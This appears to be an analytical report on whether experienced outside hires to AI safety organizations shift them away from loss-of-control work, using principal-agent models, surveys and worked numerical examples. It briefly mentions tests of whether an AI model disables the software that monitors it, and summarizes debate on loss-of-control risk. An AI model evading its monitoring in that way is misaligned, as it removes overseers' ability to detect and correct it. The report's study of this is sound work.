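# Mission drift when senior recruits to AI safety organizations give catastrophic risk lower priority

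## What is the worry about senior recruits, and what would count as drift?

AI safety organizations are research institutes, advocacy groups and grantmakers that try to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI. The field is small. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) puts it at between 1,100 and a few thousand people. It is also young, and many of its people came from computer science or from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Organizations that want to influence governments therefore look outside the field, to former officials, lawyers and policy professionals. A senior recruit is someone hired mainly for experience, standing and contacts gained elsewhere. Some people in the field worry that senior recruits bring mission drift. Drift here means a lasting shift in an organization's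 work away from its founding purpose that nobody with authority over that purpose openly chose.

An invented example shows the hiring choice behind the worry. An institute with ten staff wants to influence a bill on AI that goes to a vote in six months. One candidate for head of policy spent fifteen years in government and can get the right committee staff on the phone, but thinks AI systems escaping human control is a remote problem compared with what terrorists or China might do with AI. The other candidate is 25, has worked on almost nothing but that problem, and knows nobody in government.

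*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of about three years of posts on hiring, describes a similar choice in hiring heads of operations, where it says the market mostly offers "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". "Aligned" here means agreeing with the employer about which risks matter most. Forum posts call this "value alignment", but "shared priorities" is plainer and avoids confusion with the technical problem of aligning AI systems. The overview presents the claim as anecdote, though a grantmaker in AI governance described much the same trade-off to its author.

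### Why organizations want senior people

For *Survey results* (2025), the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run organizations in the field. They had trouble finding good chiefs of staff and people with policy experience. Its guide to management careers in the field, *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, cites two surveys in which senior management and operations jobs were the hardest to fill. These jobs carry a lot of discretion. A chief operating officer helps to set strategy, and a chief of staff may sit in on most of the chief executive's meetings, run a hiring round or draft public statements. Funding adds to the pressure to fill these jobs, since some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on these threats in the coming years.

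MATS Research, which runs a training programme for AI safety researchers, held 23 interviews across the field in late 2025, only a few of them about governance. The main gap for governance roles was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how a rule gets made, and much of that knowledge (when to push, whom to ask, how to work with both parties) does not come from reading. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, reports in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* that employers want a policy lead who cares about AI risk, has worked directly with government and has a strong network there, but who does not need years of experience in AI safety.

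It is less clear that they need people as senior as the former official in the example. The leaders who answered 80,000 Hours thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found almost no public information about what policy organizations need, only some unpublished data that point to "experienced political operators". So there may often be a third candidate, with two years in a legislature and the right priorities. That person probably lacks standing. Several employers in *AI safety is maturing* (2026), a study based on seven interviews and one written reply, said that outside relationships and professional judgement take years, sometimes decades, to build.

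### Four priorities

The two candidates for the institute's job might both say that AI is dangerous. They differ over which danger, or which goal, comes first. Four priorities matter here:

- Loss of control is the risk that advanced AI systems act against human intentions and that people cannot correct or stop them. Work on it includes testing whether a model will try to disable the software that monitors it.
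- Misuse is harm done by people who use AI deliberately, for example in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. Work on it includes checking how much a chatbot would help a novice to grow a dangerous virus.
- Present harms are damage that AI already does, such as bias, fraud or harm to children. Work on them includes auditing the software that sorts job applications.
- Competitiveness is the aim of keeping one's own country or companies ahead in AI. Work on it includes lobbying for subsidies to domestic chip factories.

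People who put present harms first do not necessarily dismiss long-term risks. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp want attention to shift from speculation about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) to who is accountable for AI systems. They say they take long-term risks seriously too. A recruit with that view could work at a safety organization in good faith.

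These categories overlap, which makes an organization's work harder to classify. Most supporters of limits on chip exports to China see them as a competitiveness measure. Some people who care mainly about catastrophe also support them, because a government that controls the supply of chips can better oversee what companies build with them. Misuse is hard to classify for a different reason. Many safety organizations included catastrophic misuse in their remit from the start, so moving from work on loss of control to work on biological weapons may not be a departure from their mission.

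### The worry and the complaint against it

In a forum discussion of hiring, one commenter warned that people without shared priorities can bring drift that "isn't significant at first, but becomes significant over time", though the same commenter agreed that professionalism matters more as organizations grow. Another forum comment describes a hypothetical in which the effective altruism movement as a whole hires better marketers, then executives with a record in fundraising. Each hire makes the movement more effective, but "at each step, your purpose changes slightly". If this account is right, nobody has an occasion to object, because no single step looks like a mistake. Neither comment includes an example of an organization that drifted this way.

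Even an honest recruit could cause drift, because anyone who carries out a delegated task settles many of the details alone, using their own judgment. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point in explaining why employers want senior staff to know the field already. These staff sometimes stand in for the leadership, and a team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years will divide its money differently from a normal nonprofit. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing*, who admitted to having managed only a handful of people, saw two solutions. An employer can hire the outsider and limit how far they rise, which is fine for an accountant but strange for almost anyone else, or it can insist on a reasonable degree of shared priorities from the start. On this view, skill can even make the problem worse. When *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* praised a workshop that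 recruited champion debaters, someone asked in reply whether they would "very persuasively convince us to pursue the wrong strategy".

There is some reason to expect outsiders to have other priorities. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk. *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* says security staff and AI safety people work from "different threat models". Security staff think about their own organization's resilience today, while AI safety people think about what more capable systems might do to society. The first claim is one writer's guess, and both describe whole professions, but the people who apply to an AI safety organization are not a random sample of their profession. Some employers in *AI safety is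 maturing* made this point, saying that anyone who applies at the field's salaries has already shown some commitment.

Experienced applicants, by contrast, say the field undervalues what they bring. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), by the same team, draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that really measured familiarity with the community: which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had joined, and whether they knew the vocabulary. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former officials are "too rigid and rule-bound" for AI work. The commenter found this baffling, since public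 health staff make decisions with poor information all the time.

These accounts come from people who were having a hard time, and most of the applicants came forward after reading the team's earlier article. The interviewers are themselves trying to move into the field, and say that this biases them towards seeing a problem. Still, the complaint is partly right, because an employer that tests for shared priorities by listening for the right words will turn away committed outsiders and let in fluent people who don't care much. So even if the worry about senior recruits is correct, it doesn't justify how some organizations act on it.

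Much of the argument is about how fast an outsider can learn. Several employers in *AI safety is maturing* said that a competent senior person picks up a working knowledge of AI safety in weeks, though one reader was "pretty skeptical" and suspected low standards. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* says that a week of reading and a weekend workshop would be enough to a reasonable degree. But people can learn the arguments without accepting them. The former official in the example could master the case for loss of control in a month, explain it well to a committee, and still rank that risk low. Fast learning answers the objection that outsiders are ignorant, but it does little to address the fear that they will steer the organization toward other priorities.

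Employers have not settled the matter either. In the interviews, some put commitment first, reasoning that people can gain knowledge later, and others put competence first. Nobody has tested the two policies against each other in this field, and an informal review of outside experts at the charity group Effective Ventures found mixed results. According to 80,000 Hours, many organizations now train and promote early-career staff instead of hiring from outside, and one expert would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the leaders on questions of strategy. The grantmaker in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* agreed that a young person with time to learn is usually the better choice, because the traits that matter most do not come with age. According to the overview, that grantmaker had also started young.

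### Drift, adaptation and framing

Suppose the institute hires the former official, and two years later most of its publications are about China. An outsider who reads its website can't tell which of several things happened.

An apparent change of mission is adaptation if the board looked at new evidence, concluded that rivalry between states had become the most likely route to catastrophe, voted to change the programme and told its funders. It is framing if the staff run the same tests for loss of control as before, but now describe them as "national security" because they found that legislators listen to those words. It is drift only if nobody decided to change the mission. For example, the official's contacts may have asked for papers on chips, the papers went well, and the next two hires were experts on chips, while the founding statement stayed on the website.

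Research on nonprofits makes a similar distinction. In *Change Can Be Good*, a draft paper on charities, Tremblay-Boire defines mission drift as the diversion of an organization's resources and activities from its formal goals, and complains that the term makes all change sound bad. The paper uses "mission adaptation" for productive change, in which an organization adjusts its programmes or refines its mission as its surroundings change. In one example, a funder encourages a food bank to open a careers service, because unemployment is why people need the food. The service is good, but it may still divert resources from the food bank's own goals. This report's definition of drift adds the condition that nobody with authority chose the change openly. Without that condition, an organization that found its founding purpose was mistaken could not correct it without being accused of drift.

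A recruit who becomes chief executive may bring in new board members, who then vote openly for a new purpose. Under the condition above, that formally counts as adaptation, though this may well be little comfort to a founder. One can still ask whether the people who held authority before the hire knew what they were agreeing to. A reply to *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* applies the same standard to hiring. According to the reply, if AI systems will soon be improving themselves, it may be right to accept long-term damage to the community for quick gains, but then "we should pursue that consciously".

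On its own, the language of national security is weak evidence of drift, because the head of a safety organization can evidently choose it without any former official in charge. *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), an episode of the Lawfare podcast, presents a strategy paper on AI far more capable than people. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI. The language isn't quite harmless, though, because an organization that stops naming its purpose in public may lose it more easily. *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* (2025) describes a field that builds political alliances on a scale that leaves little room for a "niche ideology or moralizing language".

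### Four checks

To tell these histories apart in a real case, one can ask four questions:

1. Did the organization record its founding purpose before the hire?
2. Did its spending or output change, and not only its wording?
3. Did the change follow the hire?
4. Did similar organizations without such a hire change less?

Judging drift requires a record of the organization's purpose from before the hire, because people may later remember whichever purpose suits them. Launch announcements and early grant descriptions are the obvious places to look. Some organizations had no firm position before the recruit arrived, so they could hardly drift from one. 80,000 Hours contrasts the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose detailed worldview affects all its work, with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank with less of a house view.

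The question about spending and output is meant to distinguish a change in priorities from a change in framing. Budgets are the best evidence, followed by staff time and then a count of publications by subject. Work on one subject, such as chip exports, can serve two priorities, so anyone counting publications also needs to check what they recommend and why. The change also has to last to count as drift, so one year of heavy work on a bill would not qualify.

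The order of events often matters in judging whether a senior recruit caused drift. A board that has already decided to turn towards national security will naturally hire someone from that field. The programme then changes after the hire, but the hire is a result of the decision. The relevant date is therefore that of the decision, if anyone recorded it.

The comparison with similar organizations controls for other things that could have changed the work, such as a new government, more capable AI systems, or a funder with new interests. In a pilot study of 52 Canadian charities by Tremblay-Boire, 15 reported that a funder had tried to impose a new activity or alter an existing one. Only three of them said they had complied, though charities may be reluctant to admit this to a researcher. Funder pressure could be stronger in AI safety, because one foundation, Coefficient Giving, probably supplies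 well over half of the philanthropic money, according to the estimate in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. If that foundation changes its priorities, organizations with and without senior recruits should change in similar ways, and a comparison would show this. But a fair comparison is hard to find. Organizations that promote their own junior staff often do so because they already fear drift, so they would probably have changed less whoever they had hired.

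## How can an honest and capable recruit change what an organization works on?

Economists treat this as a problem of delegation. A principal, such as a board or a funder, gives a task to an agent, who usually knows more about it but may have somewhat different aims. The preference gap is the difference between what the principal wants done and what the agent would choose to do. This gap can exist even when the agent is hardworking and honest. Suppose the ten-person institute hires the former official as head of policy, and the official sincerely thinks that a paper on chips will do more good than another paper on loss of control.

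### Who really decides

The gap is hard to see in an interview. The board can check where the official worked and whom they know, but not how they would divide a budget they have never had to divide. The official may not know either. Someone who has spent fifteen years on other subjects can agree in good faith that loss of control matters, and find out only on the job how little time they want to give it.

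After the hire, the board can still overrule the official, but it needs information to do that well. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a principal and an agent each put effort into learning about the possible projects. A principal who has learned enough picks the project they like best. Otherwise, if their aims overlap enough, the principal does better to approve whatever the agent recommends than to do nothing or pick blindly.

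As a hypothetical example, suppose the board learns enough to judge for itself in 20% of decisions. In the other 80%, the official has a worked-out proposal nine times out of ten and the board approves it, so the official's choice is adopted in 72% of all decisions. If the official and a well-informed board would pick the same project 70% of the time, then about 22% of all decisions go to a project that a well-informed board would not have chosen. The board isn't careless to approve these proposals, because if it refused every proposal it hadn't studied, it would also reject the ones it would have wanted, which account for about half of all decisions.

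Several ordinary conditions give the agent more real authority. A superior who oversees too many people loses control over each of them, and an urgent decision leaves less time to check a proposal. Fast hiring also weakens control, because superiors need experience with new staff before they can monitor them well. Dividing oversight among several principals can weaken it too, since each may leave the checking to the others. A young institute with a part-time board, four funders and a vote in six months meets most of these conditions. Aghion and Tirole see some benefit in this, because an agent who expects a superior to overrule them puts less effort into finding projects.

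They also consider a principal who lets the agent go ahead and steps in afterwards. Stepping in does some harm of its own, so the principal reverses a decision only if the decision does more harm than reversing it would. Suppose that stopping a programme would do the institute 5 units of harm, in wasted work and awkward calls to funders, and that each of four new programmes does 2 units of harm to the mission. The board is right to let each one stand, but together they do 8 units of harm. Aghion and Tirole don't follow their case through a series of decisions like this, but the example fits the fear of the forum commenter who imagined a movement changing its purpose slightly with each sensible hire.

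### What people can count

An organization can also drift even when the recruit shares its priorities, if some of its work is easier to measure than the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

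In the paper's model, the agent has one stock of effort to divide between tasks and enjoys a certain amount of work for its own sake. On a fixed wage, the agent is willing to divide that effort however the principal asks. If the principal pays for the measured task and cannot pay for the unmeasured one, all the effort goes to the measured task. So when the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the other task can be measured well.

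A head of policy can count hearings, citations and meetings with legislators. Progress on loss of control is much harder to count. The institute could count the tests it ran on AI models, but not how far those tests lowered the chance of a catastrophe. (Hearings don't measure influence very well either, though they look more like it.)

The institute pays a fixed salary, so by this reasoning it has already chosen the right contract. But other people reward the countable work, and the board can't set those rewards to zero. A funder may consider that work when deciding on a renewal, and a future employer may consider it when hiring. A senior recruit with a career outside the field may respond to these rewards more strongly, but a committed 25-year-old who needs the next grant feels much the same pull. If an institute does less work on loss of control after a senior hire, the cause could be its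 funder's reporting requirements.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving measurable tasks to one person and unmeasurable tasks to another. An institute could assign hearings to one employee and loss of control to another, and judge their work differently. But somebody still has to divide the budget between them, and the person who handles hearings will have more to show. They also suggest restricting an employee's outside activities most tightly when the employer can't measure the employee's main work. For a head of policy, that might mean fewer advisory posts and television appearances.

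The evidence in the paper comes from business. Makers of electronic components, for instance, tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent representatives where they found it hard to measure each person's sales. That fits the model, but selling components is very different from policy work.

### What the board hears

Boards that can't check everything rely on what staff tell them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse a well-informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different preferences. The sender faces no penalty for what they say, and the receiver can't verify it. They prove that the sender then reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the messages are more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

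For example, suppose the institute has to decide what share of its budget to spend on a bill. The best share for the board depends on facts that only the official knows, and beforehand every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely to be best. The official always wants to spend 10 percentage points more than is best for the board. If the board took exact figures at face value, an official who knew that 40% was best for the board would report 50%. The board would learn to subtract 10, the official would learn to add more, and eventually the board could learn nothing from the figures.

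The official can credibly send only two vague messages: "low", meaning under 30%, to which the board responds by spending 15%, and "high", meaning over 30%, to which it responds by spending 65%. An official who knows that 20% is right would like the board to spend 30%, a gap of 10 points. Since 15% is closer to 30% than 65% is, the official truthfully answers "low". With a gap of 5 points, the official could credibly distinguish up to three ranges, and with a gap of 1 point, up to seven. With a gap of 25 points or more, the board learns nothing from the official.

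The model can also apply to honest recruits, because a lot of advice is not based on an exact figure. An honest person would not report 50% when they knew that 40% was right, but an official who badly wants to work on a bill may describe its chances as good, believe this, and be able to defend it.

People are also more truthful than the model predicts, at least in the laboratory. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), 466 participants in Amsterdam played managers and workers. Only the worker knew which of four situations had come up. In three, both players wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. The experimenters set the chance of this conflict at 25%, 40% or 60%. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much they revealed, the workers' messages scored 0.74, 0.70 and 0.67 respectively, although the standard prediction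 at 60% was 0.

These averages combine two very different situations. Workers mostly told the truth when interests coincided. When interests conflicted, they usually lied, and they admitted the conflict or declined to advise in at most 12% of cases. For a board, this means advice is least reliable on the questions where it and the official disagree, and the board may not know which questions those are. But the players were anonymous strangers with modest sums at stake, and a head of policy who has to face the same board next month will probably be more candid.

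Advice can go wrong even when the adviser and the organization want almost the same things. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, find that experts who want to be seen as accurate can credibly pass on only part of what they know. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, study an agent who agrees with the principal about the projects but places no value on the principal's option of rejecting them all. The agent sometimes recommends a project that looks better to the principal even when both would be better off with a different one. A head of policy, whether an outside recruit or an insider, might fear that the board will spend the money elsewhere and so propose a tidy paper on export rules instead of a riskier study that both sides would have preferred.

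Poor advice gives the board a reason to hand over the decision altogether. Dessein (2002) argues in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent as long as their conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the budget example with a gap of 10 points, the two vague messages leave the board an average of 14.5 points away from its own best share. If the official set the budget, the board would be only 10 points away. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. So a board can have good reasons to let an official set its agenda, even if it never chose the direction the agenda then takes.

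This result assumes that the board knows how far the official's aims differ from its own, and in which direction. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that when the principal doesn't know this, advice may work better than delegation. A board that misjudged the official at the interview lacks this knowledge. Managers in the experiment dealt with the risk by limiting the workers' choices. When they delegated, they let workers choose from an average of 2.6 of the three projects when the chance of conflict was lowest, and 1.7 when it was highest.

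### What a bias costs

Whether an organization should accept a recruit's bias depends on how much better the recruit's judgement is in other respects. In a simple model of this trade-off, possible actions lie on a line, and the loss from a decision is the squared distance between the action taken and the best action for the organization's founding purpose. A miss of 4 therefore produces sixteen times the loss of a miss of 1. The average loss is the variance of the decision-maker's errors plus the square of their bias, which is their average error in one direction. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) uses this form of loss in its model of advice.

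Suppose a junior shares the organization's priorities and makes errors with no consistent direction and a variance of 9, so a typical error is about 3. The senior recruit's errors have a variance of only 1 but a bias of b. The average loss is 9 for the junior and b² + 1 for the senior. The senior is the better choice when b² + 1 < 9, which means when b is below about 2.83.

These numbers are illustrative, and a real board could not measure either quantity with any precision. Even so, the result surprisingly favors the senior recruit, who can miss in the same direction every time, by nearly as much as the junior's typical error, and still do better on average.

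However, this calculation covers a single decision, while mission drift results from many. Random errors partly cancel out over a series of decisions, but a bias does not. Over ten independent decisions, the variance of the average error falls to 0.9 for the junior and 0.1 for the senior, but b² stays the same. If the average direction is what matters, the senior is better only when b is below about 0.89. The former official could therefore be the right person to handle one bill but not to set the institute's agenda for the next five years.

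### Rounds of hiring

A recruit's bias can also spread through the people they hire, even without favouritism. In Che and Kartik's model, advisers who disagree with the decision maker hold back some of what they find, so the decision maker does best with a like-minded adviser if the adviser's effort is not in question. The same is true if the decision maker plans to delegate the decisions. A busy head of policy who wants a deputy to take over half the work would therefore choose someone who shares their own views, which may differ from the founders'. This is a deduction from a model, and real heads of policy may hire for other reasons.

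Suppose that each round of hiring adds a bias of 1. The official starts 1 away from the founding purpose and hires deputies who are 2 away, and the deputies hire staff who are 3 away. If each new group takes over the decisions, the loss is 2, then 5, then 10, so the advantage over the junior is gone in the third round.

It is a strong assumption that every round of hiring moves the bias by the same amount in the same direction. If the official hired exact copies of themselves, the bias would stay at 1 and the loss at 2. If each round moved the bias by 1 in a random direction, the average loss would grow much more slowly.

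| Round of hiring | Senior, bias always grows in one direction | Senior, bias moves in a random direction | Junior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 17 | 5 | 9 |
| 8 | 65 | 9 | 9 |

So it matters a lot whether successive hires lean the same way, and that probably depends as much on the applicants as on the person choosing among them. An official who advertises for experts on chips will meet many people who think of AI mainly as a contest with China, and might end up with a lopsided team even if they wanted a balanced one. An applicant pool with more varied views would bring the institute closer to the slower of the two paths.

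### Short timelines

Many people in AI safety think that a catastrophe could come within years. If they are right, drift has fewer rounds of hiring to build up. If a round takes 18 months and the most important decisions will fall within three years, the institute has time for two rounds. The senior's team would lose 2 in the first round and 5 in the second, against 9 in each for the junior. A junior also has less time to improve, so training early-career staff is less likely to be worthwhile.

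The senior looks even better when losses are totaled across rounds. Even if the bias grows by 1 every round, the senior's losses total 34 after four rounds, compared with 36 for the junior. The senior's total becomes larger only in the fifth round, when it reaches 60 compared with the junior's 45.

On the other hand, short timelines leave less time to correct a mistake. A board that notices drift in year three can replace the head of policy and rebuild the team if it has ten years, but if it has only three, the important decisions may already have been made. Adding up the losses may also be wrong, because the rounds are unlikely to matter equally. If companies and governments decide near the end how to handle the most dangerous systems, an organization should care most about where it stands at that point.

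People who think little time is left also tend to hurry. In this model, drift builds up with each round of hiring, however long a round takes, and an institute with a large new grant could go through three rounds in a year. Its board would have the least real authority during that period, for the reasons Aghion and Tirole give about urgency and fast growth. Short timelines are therefore a better reason to hire a senior person for a specific job, such as getting a bill passed, than to let that person build a department.

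### When a different opinion helps

Che and Kartik show that a recruit's different outlook can also benefit an organization, because people who disagree with the boss have more reason to look for evidence. In their basic model, an adviser and a decision maker want the same thing but start with different beliefs about the facts, and each knows what the other believes. The adviser can put effort into searching for evidence, and can withhold what they find but can't fake it.

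An adviser who agrees with the decision maker gains from evidence only because it reduces uncertainty, while one who disagrees also expects it to change the decision maker's mind. Suppose the evidence is good enough to close half of any disagreement, the gain from reduced uncertainty is 0.5, and the adviser's loss from disagreement is the square of the difference in opinion. If the two differ by 1, the loss is 1² = 1 without evidence and 0.5² = 0.25 with it. This adviser therefore gains 0.5 + 1 − 0.25 = 1.25 from finding evidence, two and a half times as much as the adviser who agrees. A known dissenter has another reason to search, because a decision maker who hears nothing from them will suspect them of hiding something and lean away from their view.

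The drawback is that the dissenter hides evidence that counts moderately against their own view. They disclose evidence that counts strongly against it, because that evidence changes their own mind about what to do. For small differences of opinion, the dissenter's extra effort outweighs the loss of information, so the decision maker does better with an adviser who disagrees slightly than with one who agrees completely. The result doesn't hold for every difference of opinion, and an official who ranks loss of control last may disagree too much for it to apply.

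If an official at the institute doubts that AI systems will escape human control and must persuade a board that thinks otherwise, the official has a good reason to find out which threats are likely. A team whose members already agree may never investigate. But this works only while the board makes the decision. An official who can set the programme alone has nobody to persuade and so has less reason to investigate, an effect Che and Kartik call complacency. They conclude that a principal should keep the authority and choose an adviser who disagrees a little, rather than delegate to someone who agrees. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* contains a related result, in which experts who make the decision learn what they themselves would like to do, while experts who must persuade someone else may gather information that is equally useful to both sides.

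Dessein recommends delegating when the gap is modest, which seems to contradict this, but his agent already has the information and might convey it only vaguely, while Che and Kartik's adviser still has to find it. The former official already knows how committees work, which is a reason to let them run the campaign for a bill. How likely we are to lose control of AI is still an open question, so the board has reason to keep the decision about what the institute studies. Keeping it only on paper isn't enough, because a board that approves 72% of decisions without studying them gives the official few occasions to persuade anyone.

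### Beliefs and values

The case for hiring a dissenter is much stronger when the disagreement is about facts. Che and Kartik distinguish a difference of opinion, which is about what is true, from a difference of preference, which is about what to do once the truth is known. Good evidence shrinks a gap in beliefs but does not change a gap in values. For example, if one piece of evidence reduces a gap in beliefs from 2 to 1, nine independent pieces of the same quality reduce it from 2 to 0.2.

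An adviser who differs only in values also has less reason to look for evidence, since they don't expect it to move the decision in their direction. So hiring someone with slightly different values isn't reliably useful. In a numerical example in the paper, the decision maker did worse as the gap in values widened from zero, but a very large gap became an advantage because the adviser worked so hard to avoid suspicion.

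Two officials might want the institute to work on competition with China for different reasons. One thinks AI systems are very unlikely to escape human control, and might change their mind after seeing a test in which a model disables its monitoring software. The other accepts that the risk is serious but cares more about keeping their own country ahead, so the same test would do little to change their priorities. In the hiring example, evidence could shrink the bias that comes from beliefs between one round and the next, but the bias that comes from values would carry over in full.

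Recruits often differ from an organization in both what they want and what they believe. Someone who cares most about their country's lead may also be inclined to believe that the main danger comes from abroad. Che and Kartik call advisers whose beliefs support their preferences "zealots", and find that they search harder for evidence than advisers who doubt that the facts will favour what they want. Zealots are also more biased than either difference alone would make them, so they have more reason to report evidence selectively.

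Even a gap in beliefs closes only if the evidence is informative. If tests on current AI systems reveal little about later, more capable ones, years of testing may leave the official and the board almost as far apart as they were at the interview. The model also assumes that both sides agree on how much weight each piece of evidence deserves. In practice, if an AI system disables its monitoring software during a test, one person may see a serious warning and another may see an artificial exercise designed to make the system fail. An official who explains away every such test will go on preferring the papers on chips, even if the disagreement with the board was originally about facts.

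## Do experienced professionals care less about loss of control, and can an employer tell?

The former official in these examples ranks loss of control low for the sake of illustration. There is very little evidence on whether real officials, lawyers and security professionals rank it lower than AI safety staff do. No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare the two groups, or at least none that is easy to find.

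### What the surveys measure

The closest evidence is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Each of the 272 experts picked, from 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top concern was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance.

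Misuse ranking first is only weak support for the worry about outsiders, because the headline figures combine everyone on the panel. According to MIT Sloan, it included AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists, and any of these groups may have been the one that put weapons first. The ranking also covered only a five-year window, so someone who expects loss of control in 2035 could honestly leave it off the list.

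The ranking also changed with the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth among top concerns but twentieth for severity. Part of the reason may be that experts rated severity only for risks in their own area, while all of them chose top concerns from the full list. An employer who asks a candidate "what worries you most about AI?" has a similar problem, because the answer may reflect recent news rather than how severe the candidate thinks each risk is.

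Another survey does record professions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). The 277 experts in *Wave 2* (2025) included 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. An automated summary of the institute's early results describes the differences between these professions as statistically small, which counts a little against the idea that policy people dismiss AI as hype. But the summary is mostly about how fast AI will advance, and someone can expect very fast progress and still worry mainly about China.

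In a later wave, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Splitting those answers by profession would test the premise better. The answers still wouldn't distinguish loss of control from a pandemic someone started with AI's help, and researchers at think tanks aren't necessarily former officials.

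Surveys of people who hold public office are even rarer. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023 and mentions only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. The earlier study asked 690 local officials about adopting technologies such as self-driving cars and automated surgery. Their answers are almost no help in judging what a former Pentagon official thinks of loss of control.

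So nobody can put a number on the gap. Outsiders may well care less on average, but an employer is hiring one person.

### Officials who do worry

Some former officials take loss of control seriously. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, put the phrase in the subtitle of *Technology Roulette*, a 2018 report on how militaries that race for superiority could lose control of the technologies they build. In October 2025 Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Signing a statement is much easier than giving up part of a budget. These examples show that people with careers in national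 security can hold this concern, but not how common it is.

AI specialists also disagree about the risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". An institute that hired an AI researcher instead of an official would still have to ask how seriously the candidate takes the risk.

Applicants also select themselves, since people who consider the risk remote are unlikely to go to much trouble to enter the field. In the interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter it, the average applicant had 15 years of experience, and 13 described the move as their most complicated career change. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs, and most reported spending hundreds of hours on courses, applications, conferences and mentoring. Their stated motives included concern about existential and catastrophic risk, but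 that could mean engineered pandemics as easily as loss of control.

Accepting the pay is a weaker test of commitment than some employers think. BlueDot Impact describes small organizations, with fewer than 50 staff, that can't match salaries at big technology companies. An engineer who leaves one of those companies to join them takes a pay cut, but a civil servant may not. One forum commenter said that effective altruist organizations funded by the movement's largest foundation pay in the top tenth of the charity sector, and a former official might get a raise. Recent job losses in government have also left experienced people looking for mission-driven work of some kind, and for some of them an AI safety job may be the best one available.

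### The case for conventional priorities

A candidate who ranks loss of control low may be right. AlgorithmWatch's call for more accountability and less speculation has an understandable appeal. Campaigners can't yet hold anyone accountable for a system that doesn't exist, but when hiring software wrongly rejects someone, there is a victim, and they can ask the employer that chose the software and the company that sold it to answer for the mistake.

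The 2026 paper *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible on the evidence it reviews. Regulators and government institutes have to divide limited resources among many risks, so if they overestimate this one, they may neglect harms that are more immediate and easier to measure.

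The conventional risks are not small either. A summary of the Delphi study, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, reports that experts saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from 18 of the 24 kinds of risk, if things go on as they are. The bar for a catastrophe was fairly low. A million deaths would count, but so would financial losses of $100 billion or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization. Still, a security professional could reasonably ask why an institute should study escaping AI systems when weapons and cyberattacks top the panel's list of concerns. On this view, the founders picked up an unusual theory in a small community, and the former official is bringing the institute back to problems that people know how to work on.

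But a risk can be hard to measure and still be large. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, loss of control would require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and are deployed in ways that give them the opportunity. The report adds that managing the risk could take substantial preparation, despite the uncertainty. If so, an institute that waits for strong evidence may start too late.

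The argument about limited resources also applies better to a regulator, which has to cover every serious risk, than to a small institute. An institute with ten staff can specialize, and it would probably add little to the work large agencies already do on cyberattacks.

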